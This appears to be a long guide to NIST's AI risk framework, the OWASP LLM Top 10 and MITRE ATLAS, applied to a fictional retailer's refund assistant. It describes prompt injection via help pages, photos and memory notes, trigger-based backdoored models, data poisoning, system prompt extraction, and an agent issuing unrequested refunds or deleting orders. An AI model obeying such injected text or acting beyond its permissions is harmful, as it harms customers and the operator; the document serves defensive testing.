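NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and links each to some of the seven characteristics. The table shows whether NIST linked each risk to "safe" or "secure and resilient", then classifies the risk by the framework's definitions of those terms.

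| Risk | NIST's labels | By definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Safe | Safety | Weapons endanger life, even if the model's own data and functions are intact |
| Confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods) | Safe | Safety | People may act on a false answer, such as a doctor relying on a wrong patient summary |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Safe; secure and resilient | Both | The content can lead to injury, and users jailbreak models to get it |
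| Data privacy | Safe; secure and resilient | Both | A leak breaches confidentiality and can expose someone to extortion |
| Environmental impacts | Safe | Safety | The definition of "safe" includes the environment |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Neither | Neither | Unfair treatment need not involve danger or unauthorised access |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement) | Safe | Safety | A person's health can suffer |
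| Information integrity | Safe | Mostly neither | False content often misleads people without endangering them |
| Information security | Safe; secure and resilient | Security | Attackers target data, code, model weights or other computer systems |
| Intellectual property | Neither | Neither for copyright, security for trade secrets | A leaked trade secret is a breach of confidentiality |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Safe | Safety | Abusive images can cause psychological and physical harm |
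| Value chain and component integration | Safe; secure and resilient | Both | A component from another company may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with it |

NIST labeled ten of the profile's twelve risks "safe" and four of those ten "secure and resilient" as well. The labels would be a poor way to divide work between a safety team and a security team, because the safety team would get nearly everything. They also conflict with the framework on intellectual property. The framework lists the theft of intellectual property through an AI system as a common security concern, but the profile's intellectual property entry has no security label.

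A footnote in the profile also groups the risks into malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society as a whole, based partly on a British-led international report. For example, confabulation is a malfunction, information security falls under misuse, and data privacy appears in all three groups. This is close to sorting by intent, and it may help a tester more than the labels do because it indicates whether to start with ordinary questions or hostile ones.

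None of the twelve risks is an agent taking a wrong action, so Larkfield's forty refunds have no clear place in the list. Confabulation covers what the assistant writes and over-reliance covers how much people trust it, but neither describes software that pays out money by mistake. NIST wrote the profile in 2024 about risks for which evidence already existed, and it deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Some of the evidence is also old now, such as the finding that language models of that time gave little help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Testers can use OWASP's entry on excessive agency to cover wrong actions by agents.

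The profile is more explicit than the framework about red teaming. Under Map 5.1, it suggests red teaming and adversarial role-play to find unforeseen failures. Under Measure 2.7, it suggests red teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning, attempts to copy a model, and use of the system to attack others. Under Measure 2.6, it suggests regularly checking whether people can get around safety measures. An appendix describes red teams made up of members of the public, specialists, a mixture of both, or people working with AI. It advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before basing policy on them. Larkfield could pair a security tester with someone from customer support, who will know how a confused or angry customer writes.

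### Scoping Larkfield's assistant

The profile distinguishes risks by their source and by the stage of a system's life when they arise, among other things. These distinctions, plus a list of what Larkfield wants to protect and whom a failure could hurt, give the testers a workable scope.

The assets include the order database, the money available for refunds, the help pages and the accounts the tools run under. The assistant's availability is also an asset, because an outage in December would cost Larkfield sales. The system prompt is one too, though Larkfield should already assume that outsiders can read it.

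The assistant can affect more people than its users. Customers who have never opened the chat still have orders in the database. A relative may be standing next to the pressure cooker when a user follows the assistant's advice. Support staff have to deal with the complaints. If the scope mentions only "users", testers might never check whether the assistant can reveal the order of someone who doesn't use it.

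The profile's lifecycle stages are design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. Larkfield controls the design, deployment and operation of its own application, but the supplier trained the model. Under Measure 1.1, the testers should record that they cannot measure the training data. They should also plan to repeat the main tests when the supplier changes the model, because an update can alter the assistant's behaviour even if Larkfield changes nothing.

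A risk may come from the model itself, its inputs, its outputs, or the people who use it, "adversarial or not" in NIST's words. A refund could be wrong because the model confused two orders, a stranger planted an instruction in a help page, or a customer lied about a cracked kettle. Larkfield should put all three causes in scope. The customer's lie would probably fool a human employee too, so Larkfield should compare the assistant's record on lying customers with its staff's record instead of expecting perfection.

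### Writing down the tolerances

Map 1.5 calls for documented risk tolerances, but no subcategory gives a figure. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces a draft guide to managing technology risk across an organisation, recommends expressing such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. A wrong refund is easy to express in pounds, but a leaked order is harder because it also harms the customer's privacy and the trust of people who hear about it.

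Suppose Larkfield's 200,000 chats a year lead to 20,000 refunds. If it accepts five wrong refunds in every thousand, it accepts 100 a year, and a £50 limit on each caps the annual loss at £5,000. That may be cheaper than paying staff to check every request. But the forty unrequested refunds could all happen in one afternoon and still fit within the annual allowance. Larkfield also needs a limit on sudden losses, and another on how much one person can collect, in case a customer finds a phrase that produces a refund every time.

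Each leaked order exposes a real person, so the natural tolerance for leaks is zero rather than an error rate, but testing alone can't show that Larkfield has prevented every leak. If testers run 3,000 independent, representative chats and see no leak, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. At 200,000 chats a year, that would still allow up to 200 leaks. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who don't send representative messages. Larkfield would do better to apply the tolerance to the design too, by requiring that the lookup tool can return only the signed-in customer's orders. Testers can then check the tool directly, regardless of what the model writes.

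The written tolerances might look like this:

| | Wrong refund | Leaked order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | At most 5 in every 1,000 refunds, and £50 each | None |
| Under attack | No customer can collect more than £50 a month without a human's approval | No message can make the lookup tool return another customer's order |
| When to switch off the tool | After three unrequested refunds in a day | After one confirmed leak |
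| Who may approve an exception | Head of customer service | Chief executive |

The figures are illustrative, and a bank or a hospital would choose very different ones. Larkfield should agree on its own before testing starts. Otherwise, a manager who learns a week before launch that the assistant gets eight refunds in a thousand wrong may be tempted to decide that ten is acceptable.

Larkfield also needs a risk tolerance for bad advice about a pressure cooker, much stricter than the one for refunds, because NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. NIST also recommends following existing safety guidelines for the sector or application. Larkfield could treat the manufacturer's manual as the standard and count any reply that contradicts its safety warnings as a failure.

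### NIST's separate documents on security

The framework's chapter on security is short, and NIST has put much of its detailed work on the subject into other documents, including AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The final 2025 edition of AI 100-2 is dated 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. A draft successor appeared on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's capabilities and knowledge are useful in a scope document. An attacker who has only seen Larkfield's chat window is a different threat from a former employee who has read the system prompt, and testers should say which one they are imitating.

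The new draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, according to NIST (2026). Comments close on 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the current final version. Larkfield's assistant issues refunds, so its testers can still use the draft for ideas about attacks on agents.

A second document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), connects AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already use to manage the security of their computer systems. NIST published it as a preliminary draft, IR 8596, in December 2025, and seven of its nine authors work for MITRE. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the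 law firm Covington, mentions customer service organisations among the examples for securing AI systems, so that is the area for Larkfield to read.

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned use cases, including single agents and assistants built on language models. Larkfield's assistant fits both, but neither overlay is ready to use. NIST had planned to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. So far it has released an annotated outline, dated January 2026, for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls in place, and a small retailer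 may well not have them.

The overlays' title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Cyber AI Profile is now called the Cyber SI Profile, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* describes it as still in development. The new term applies to AI systems of any capability, including simple assistants. NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so testers need to search under both names.

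Separate documents make sense for security teams because they can add AI to procedures they already follow. But a company may fund the work that has detailed instructions and neglect the rest. Larkfield could adopt every security document on this list and still have an assistant that gives dangerous advice to a customer who asks an honest question.

Some of NIST's other recent work covers both safety and security. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Handling these together would let Larkfield use one procedure for the leaked address and the forty refunds. NIST has also drafted AI 200-2, a method for designing evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it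 as a four-stage way for organisations to build tests around their own objectives instead of relying on standard ones. The method would support the Measure function, though it was still a draft when comments closed in October.

### The unfinished revision

NIST still describes its revision of the framework as in progress. The White House's July 2025 instruction to remove certain subjects may affect a tester's work less than it first appears. The chapters containing the definitions and the 72 subcategories never use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", but they refer to diversity and equity, most directly in Govern 3, on who takes part in decisions about risk, and in Map 1.2, on the mix of people who establish a system's context. The definitions of "safe" and "secure and resilient" mention none of these subjects.

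The Generative AI Profile would change more if NIST applied the same instruction to it, because its entry on information integrity discusses misinformation at length. The profile would still cover an invented returns policy under confabulation. Losing the diversity provisions could cause practical problems even for a company with no interest in the politics, since a team of fluent English writers may not think to test how the assistant handles customers who aren't fluent.

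NIST's plans for critical infrastructure suggest that it will keep the seven characteristics. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note from April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a profile for infrastructure operators that uses the characteristics as the framework defines them. The profile would address both safety and security, covering fail-safe operation and graceful degradation as well as resistance to attack. The note is only a plan, and its examples, such as autonomous vehicles and plant monitoring, are far from online retail. But it also aims to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers can act on, and that aim applies to any company that rents a model. Larkfield could start by sending its supplier the table of tolerances and asking which ones the model's own tests support.

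## Listing an application's weaknesses with the OWASP Top 10

Larkfield has decided how much failure it will accept, but its testers still need to know where failures could start. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists ten places to look. The 2025 edition is a good one to learn first, even though OWASP has replaced it, because many reports still use its numbering and the 2026 edition keeps nine of its ten names.

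### The ten entries of the 2025 edition

The table restates each entry as a question about Larkfield's assistant. The last column gives an example of harm that could happen without an attack.

| Entry | Question about the assistant | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Can text in a message, photo or help page change what the assistant does? | A note meant for staff changes its replies |
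| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Can one customer's details reach another? | The lookup tool returns the wrong order |
| LLM03 Supply chain | Who supplies the model and other software, and how would Larkfield learn of a change? | The supplier stops maintaining the model |
| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | Who can alter the material the assistant learned from or answers from? | Poisoning is usually deliberate, but careless data can have similar effects |
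| LLM05 Improper output handling | Does Larkfield's code check the model's text before displaying it or acting on it? | A malformed refund request crashes the payment system |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | Can the tools do more than the job needs? | The assistant refunds orders that nobody complained about |
| LLM07 System prompt leakage | Would anything go wrong if every customer read the instructions? | Very little, because somebody has to exploit what they read |
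| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Can the help-page search return a passage that this customer should not see? | Staff notes turn up in an ordinary answer |
| LLM09 Misinformation | Does the assistant state false things that customers will act on? | It tells a customer that a hot pressure cooker is safe to open |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | Can one conversation run up a large bill? | The assistant repeats a failed lookup hundreds of times |

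Prompt injections can take forms that a tester may not think of. OWASP (2024) describes a résumé that splits a malicious instruction into pieces, which take effect when the model reads them together. Other attackers encode the instruction, write it in several languages or hide it in a picture. If Larkfield lets customers upload photographs of broken goods, an attacker could hide an instruction in one of them. The damage depends largely on what the model can access, so the trick that adds "marmalade" to a reply could gain an attacker £50 once the model can use the refund tool.

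Personal data can leak from several parts of an application. The assistant might look up the wrong order, or a customer's address might enter the supplier's training data and appear in somebody else's conversation months later. OWASP warns that a model may not always follow an instruction to withhold such data.

The supply chain entry covers what Larkfield gets from others, including models, datasets and ordinary software packages. A model is harder to inspect than a package because nobody can spot a hidden behaviour by reading its numbers. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker changes a popular model so that it scores well on safety benchmarks but misbehaves in response to particular triggers. Larkfield rents its model from an established supplier, so it is more likely to face a scenario in which the supplier changes its terms and starts training on customers' chats unless Larkfield opts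 out. Private data would then go somewhere it shouldn't without anyone breaking in.

Data poisoning means manipulating the material a model learns from or the documents an application retrieves. A poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests may never reveal the poisoning. Of these sources, Larkfield controls only the help pages, where poisoning is easily confused with prompt injection. A false sentence about when a lid can come off is poisoned data, while a sentence telling the assistant to issue a refund is an injected instruction. A stranger needs the same access to write either, so testers can start by finding out who can edit the pages.

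Improper output handling means that an application passes the model's text to other software without adequately checking it. A browser may run a script contained in a reply, and a database may run a command that the model wrote. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because a user's prompt can shape the output. The problem is the same as in SQL injection, except that the unsafe text comes from the model instead of a website visitor. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat-based database tool to delete every table, and the application runs the resulting command unchecked. In another, which involves no attacker, a general-purpose model sends an unchecked response to a tool with administrative functions, and the tool shuts down for maintenance.

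OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Larkfield's lookup tool has excessive functionality if it can also change delivery addresses. It has excessive permissions if it connects through an account that can read every order. The assistant has excessive autonomy if it pays large refunds without requiring anyone to confirm them.

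OWASP added system prompt leakage in 2025 because many developers had assumed that users couldn't see their system prompts, and incidents had shown that they could. A Larkfield customer who learns about the £50 limit might invent a claim for £49, which is a nuisance. A leaked password would be far worse. The main mistake, though, would be putting a password in the prompt.

The entry on vectors and embeddings was also new, and OWASP wrote it after practitioners asked for guidance on securing RAG. Unless developers add a check, the search retrieves the same passages no matter who is asking. If Larkfield keeps notes about suspected fraud in the same store as its help pages, an innocent question about a refused refund could retrieve them. An attacker might also write a passage designed to match a common question, or try to reconstruct private text from stolen embeddings.

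Models produce misinformation because they generate likely text, whether or not it is true. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers. It also cites court cases that ChatGPT invented, which caused trouble in real legal proceedings. If Larkfield's assistant invented a returns policy, that would be a small version of the Air Canada case.

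The entry on unbounded consumption expands an earlier one on denial of service to include unexpected costs. If Larkfield pays its supplier by the token, someone who sends very long messages all night can run up its bill without taking the website down. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes. An agent stuck in a loop can also use up a budget, even without an attacker.

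### Safety failures on a security list

OWASP publishes the Top 10 as a security document, but it also covers harm that nobody intended. In a scenario from the misinformation entry, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP comments that the "safety and security breakdown did not require a malicious attacker".

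OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that enables damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists a harmless but badly written prompt and a poorly performing model as example causes before it lists prompt injection.

The list therefore covers all three failures that Larkfield's tester recorded. The pressure cooker advice is misinformation, and the forty unrequested refunds resulted from excessive agency. The leaked address belongs under both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The first two are safety failures when judged by intent, so a team that works through the whole list will do some safety work whether or not it calls itself a safety team.

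A chatbot's mistake can be a security vulnerability even when no attacker caused it, because attackers can still exploit it. If a coding assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist, the mistake alone would waste only a few minutes of a developer's time. But OWASP describes criminals who experiment with coding assistants to find out which non-existent packages they tend to recommend. The criminals then publish malicious packages under those names, and developers who trust the recommendation install them.

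Misinformation belongs on the list under either definition of a vulnerability, but a security team may test for it only as a security problem. A tester could spend a week sending hostile messages and never ask an ordinary question, such as when it is safe to open a pressure cooker.

### Bias, toxic output and other gaps

The 2025 list has no entry for unfair or offensive output. OWASP mentions both as possible results of other weaknesses. It says biased output can come from prompt injection, a compromised model or poisoned data, and toxic content can come from poisoning or poor filtering. The misinformation entry also lists bias in the training data as a cause of false statements.

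Suppose Larkfield's assistant approves refunds less often for customers who write in imperfect English, though nobody has attacked it and its replies contain no false statements. NIST's fairness characteristic fits this problem much better than OWASP's data poisoning entry because it covers unequal treatment whatever its cause. OWASP does note that unverified training data makes biased output more likely, but Larkfield can't inspect the training data, so a tester who filed the problem under data poisoning would be guessing at the cause.

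The Top 10 doesn't cover accurate but dangerous advice either. If a customer asks, without using any trick, how to block a pressure cooker's safety valve and the assistant explains correctly, the answer is neither misinformation nor the result of a jailbreak. The list also doesn't cover the effect of long conversations on a lonely or distressed user. NIST's Generative AI Profile includes that effect under human-AI configuration.

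These gaps are reasonable in a list of ten security risks, and OWASP could not have closed them all without a much longer document. They become a problem when a company treats a completed Top 10 review as evidence that its product is safe. Larkfield's testers should add unfair treatment, offensive replies and dangerous advice to their own list before they begin.

### What moved in August 2026

The 2026 edition changed the position of eight entries.

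| Entry, by its 2026 name | 2025 place | 2026 place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
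| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Press reports don't all agree on this order. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells application security tools, quotes OWASP's document at length and gives the order in the table. SC Media gives the same order, but Cyber Security News puts misinformation eighth and unbounded consumption last. The security company DeepStrike found in November that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries. The 2026 document itself is the most reliable source for a rank. Pages from before 3 August 2026 that describe a "2026 edition" are unreliable, because OWASP had not yet published one.

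Fewer risks changed position relative to the others than the table suggests. Apart from excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling, the risks are in the same order as before. Supply chain, for example, fell from third to fourth only because excessive agency passed it. A tester who sees that a risk has a lower rank should check whether the risk itself has changed.

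Improper output handling had the largest fall, five places, but that doesn't mean the risk has receded. Invicti reports that OWASP widened the entry to cover chat windows that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a reply, which is how the image link in OWASP's earlier example leaked a private conversation. The entry now also covers programmers' command windows, where invisible control characters in a model's output can change what appears on the screen. Only the automatic fetching applies to Larkfield's assistant, because it runs in a browser.

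Excessive agency rose in the ranking because companies now use models differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when the list began, most applications were simple chat interfaces or carried out a single step. By 2026, agents with lasting memory, tools and access to files had become normal. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, is sceptical about the new ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so reducing its agency could leave a company less secure.

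Maccherone's objection has some force for an agent that maintains software, because such an agent may need to change a great deal. It has less force against OWASP's entry, which defines agency as excessive only when it goes beyond what the job requires. Larkfield's assistant doesn't need to repair anything, so it could do its job just as well with fewer permissions.

OWASP also rewrote the entry on unbounded consumption to focus on requests that cost an attacker almost nothing to send but cost the application's owner a lot to answer. Models that reason at length before answering have widened this gap, as have requests that include images or set off a series of tools. Larkfield might limit each customer to fifty messages a day and still receive a large bill if each message triggers a hundred model calls.

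The misinformation entry changed because false output now has more ways to cause damage. The 2025 version focused on people who trust a fluent answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition also covers output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. At Larkfield, an assistant might wrongly conclude that a customer returned a kettle and then pay the refund. A tester can file that under misinformation for the false conclusion and under excessive agency for the power to act on it.

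### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The old name suggested only that a customer could extract the developer's instructions. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the developer-training company SecureFlag, also counts retrieved policy text and tool descriptions as hidden context. Leaking any of this can help an attacker, so a tester who tried to extract only the system prompt would miss most of the possible leaks.

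The 2026 edition treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks easier. Suppose a customer persuades Larkfield's assistant to print the description of its refund tool. The description shows that the tool takes an order number, an amount and a reason, and that one accepted reason is "damaged in transit". The customer can now write a prompt injection that asks for a refund in the form the tool accepts. If the description also mentioned a tool for changing delivery addresses, the customer would have a second target.

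According to Invicti, OWASP's severity scale for this entry runs from informational to critical. A critical leak gives an attacker what they need to steal large amounts of data or run their own code on the company's machines. The scale is more useful than recording only whether the prompt leaked. It lets a Larkfield tester distinguish a leaked instruction to be polite, which is worth noting but leaves very little to fix, from a leaked database password, which is an emergency.

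### The model as a component and the model as an actor

In the 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10, OWASP distinguished the list's scope from that of its companion, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM Top 10 covers models that serve as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act and can affect other systems. The agentic list's ten entries include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. OWASP considers neither list complete on its own.

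Larkfield could have built its refund system with the model as either a component or an actor. As a component, the model would read a complaint and label it "damaged", "late" or "other", and ordinary code would decide what happens next. A wrong label would do limited harm. Larkfield chose to make the model an actor, which decides which tool to call, reads the result and decides what to do after that, although it can take only a few actions.

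The two lists overlap. Excessive agency ranks third on the LLM list, which covers components, even though it concerns a model's actions. The 2026 edition therefore refers readers from excessive agency and unbounded consumption to the Agentic Top 10. As a rough rule, a tester can use the LLM list for a failure that takes one step, such as a single wrong refund, and the agentic list for one that builds up over several steps or sessions.

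Memory shows why the second list is necessary. Suppose Larkfield lets the assistant keep notes about each customer, and a customer writes in a chat that a manager has approved all their future refunds. The assistant saves this as a note. A week later the customer reports a broken toaster, and the assistant finds the note and gives a refund without asking for a photograph. Each conversation looks harmless on its own, so a tester who clears the assistant's memory before every test would never see the failure. The assistant doesn't keep notes now, but Larkfield's testers should go through the Agentic Top 10 again if that changes.

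### How the vote and the incident data made the ranking

In the 2026 ranking, the practitioners' vote counted for about 75% and the incident data for about 25%. The project sorted the incidents with classifiers, programs that assign records to categories. Only 6,639 of the 7,714 records had enough detail to use.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders said they gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a product of consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to override what practitioners know. They also thought that a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move an entry noticeably when the vote and the data were far apart.

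Misinformation had the largest gap between the two rankings, near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident data. It still rose only two places. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incident data. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in both.

OWASP probably combined scores rather than averaging positions, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the data. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the data. With a weight of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the data, its average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would average 2 if it came second in both, and it would have taken first place.

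With invented scores out of 100, prompt injection might get 100 from the vote and 10 from the incidents, for a weighted total of 77.5. Disclosure might get 70 and 80, for a total of 72.5. If the vote and the incidents had equal weight, the totals would be 55 and 75, and disclosure would rank first. Prompt injection's first place therefore mainly reflects how strongly practitioners feel about it.

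### Why the record contains so little prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to the effort teams spend on defence, which it calls a "defense effect". Invicti goes further, saying that low counts mean the defences are working. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, gave ReversingLabs much the same explanation.

This could well be true, but the count alone is not enough to support it. The number of recorded attacks could be low because defences are strong, but also because attacks are rare, nobody reports them, or the people counting them put them under another heading.

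Steve Wilson's own account complicates this explanation. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models can't be what keeps the count low. The surrounding software could still be reducing it, because an application that limits what a fooled model can do may suffer an injection without an incident. On that reading, the low count is evidence that applications contain the damage, but little evidence about whether anyone can block the attack.

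Under-reporting is a serious alternative explanation. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot can often recognise it, complain and show the conversation to a journalist or a court, but an injected instruction may be invisible to the person it harms. If a line on a help page made Larkfield's assistant reveal a customer's address, the customer might know only that a stranger had turned up at the door. Larkfield might find and delete the line without telling anyone outside the company, so no public database would contain the case, however weak Larkfield's defences had been.

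The choice of databases could also have skewed the counts. Vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws in software that people install, where users need to know which version to update. A company that runs its own assistant can fix it without publishing anything. In *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science*, Daniel Miessler, a project leader at OWASP, wrote that the companies supplying data for earlier OWASP lists had looked for different flaws and reported them in different ways, so calculations on the combined figures weren't science. The 2026 project avoided some commercial bias by using public databases, but it still depended on what other people had chosen to collect.

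Flaws are also hard to count consistently. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data*, which covers its list for web applications, explains that automated tools report every instance of a flaw, while human testers usually report one finding with several examples. OWASP therefore counted how many applications had the flaw at least once. Counts of incidents involving language models have a similar problem. One record of an injection flaw in a popular assistant might stand for thousands of attacks, whereas each lawyer who submits invented cases to a court can produce a separate record.

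Misclassification may matter most, because prompt injection is a way of causing harm, while many of the other entries describe the harm or the conditions that allowed it. OWASP's main example of excessive agency is an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker in response to a malicious email. This event is a prompt injection, an information leak and a case of excessive agency at once. A classifier that gives each record a single label based on the most visible result will file many injections under other entries.

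The 1,075 records without enough detail could include more injections. A brief report may mention that a chatbot revealed private data but not how. The 6,639 usable records average about 600 for each of the eleven categories, so the 1,075 could change the order of the categories if a large share of them began with an injection. There is no particular reason to think that most of them did, but the possibility is another reason to be cautious about the count.

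Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If OWASP is right, companies with weak defences should suffer many more injection incidents than similar companies with strong ones. If under-reporting is the main cause, companies' private records should contain far more injections than public databases do. The classification problem would be the easiest to investigate, because reviewers could reread a few hundred records and note the cause and the result separately. Until somebody does this work, the defence effect is a reasonable guess that supports the order practitioners had already chosen.

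The same caution applies to misinformation. OWASP discounts the data for making prompt injection look minor, yet accepts the same data as a warning that misinformation is serious. False answers are easy to notice and make good news stories, so the record may exaggerate how common they are compared with hidden attacks. Misinformation probably deserves more attention than practitioners gave it, since the harm in those records did happen, but its exact rank in the data is much less certain.

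### What a rank means for one application

A risk's rank reflects opinion and evidence about LLM applications in general, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular application will fail. OWASP's incident records don't include the number of applications that ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The ranking also doesn't show whether the first risk is slightly more serious than the second or ten times more serious.

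The order is most useful to a team that knows little about its own application. It would do well to start with prompt injection, information leaks and excessive agency, and it can cite OWASP to get the time and money for that work. The gap between the vote and the incidents is also useful. If Larkfield's engineers, like the voters, put misinformation near the bottom, they should ask whether they have checked the assistant's answers or only assumed they were fine.

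After that, the details of the application should decide the order. Supply chain is fourth on OWASP's list, but a day may be enough for it, because Larkfield can do little except question its supplier and keep its own software up to date. Misinformation is seventh, but Larkfield's testers might reasonably spend a week on it, because the company sells products that can burn people. If the assistant gives dangerously wrong advice in one chat out of 10,000, it will give 20 such answers in a year of 200,000 chats, and any of them could injure someone.

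Improper output handling comes last, but its importance to Larkfield depends on the chat window. The risk belongs near the top if the window loads any image that a reply links to, because an attacker could use the image to send a conversation elsewhere. A window that displays only plain text prevents this. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, and they should worry Larkfield very little while the searchable store contains only public help pages. They would matter more if somebody added the fraud notes.

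## Tracing an attack with MITRE ATLAS

Larkfield's testers can use OWASP's list to find weak points in the assistant, but an attacker often needs to exploit several in a row. A thief who wants a refund has to get text into the model's input, get the model to act on it and get the refund paid. ATLAS names and numbers steps like these, and rates the evidence for each one.

### How MITRE organises the catalogue

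ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques for reaching them. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. For example, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, and indirect prompt injection is its sub-technique AML.T0051.001. ATLAS also contains controls, called mitigations, and case studies of particular attacks.

MITRE's July 2026 data file has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. The two tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers how the attacker tailors an attack to that model. At Larkfield, anyone with a customer account can reach the model by opening a chat.

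Each technique has labels for the systems it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or an organisation's ordinary computers. Larkfield's testers can save time by skipping techniques labelled only for predictive AI, such as altering a picture so that a classifier misreads it. But they should read through those entries once before skipping them, because the labels aren't always right. A June 2026 sub-technique about stolen login cookies mentions chat histories and customer support systems, yet its only label is predictive AI.

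The case studies come from both real attacks and research. Of the first thirty, MITRE classes 23 as exercises and seven as incidents. In one incident, two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million. None of the seven incidents was an attack on an LLM application, although several of the exercises were.

### What the maturity labels show

In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity label to each technique to show the level of evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 file lists 18 techniques and sub-techniques as feasible, 92 as demonstrated and 68 as realized.

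A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. ATLAS labels both prompt injection as a whole and direct injection "realized", but indirect injection only "demonstrated". A tester who finds an indirect injection and quotes the label for prompt injection as a whole would overstate the evidence.

The labels can also understate it. ATLAS labels extracting a system prompt "feasible" and discovering one "demonstrated", though the two entries describe nearly the same act. Yet OWASP added its entry on system prompt leakage in response to real incidents. A low label may therefore mean only that MITRE hasn't linked an incident to that entry. Larkfield can use the maturity labels to decide what to test first, but a "feasible" label is a poor reason to leave a technique out of testing.

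### Why an accident has no entry

The tactics all start from "the adversary", and most technique descriptions begin with "Adversaries may". Because this wording assumes an attacker, it is hard to classify an accident, even when the events look the same as in an attack.

Suppose Larkfield's order-cleaning agent deletes live orders. ATLAS includes a technique called Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, labeled realized, which fits exactly if a stranger tricked the agent into deleting the orders. If the agent confused live orders with test orders, the tool and the damage are the same, but the event fits no ATLAS tactic because there is no adversary.

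ATLAS similarly covers false output only when an attacker makes use of it. Two techniques involve hallucinations, which are things a model has made up. In one, an attacker finds out what a model tends to invent, and in the other, an attacker publishes something harmful under an invented name. The catalogue can therefore cover an invented software package if a criminal registers its name, but not an invented returns policy that misleads an honest customer.

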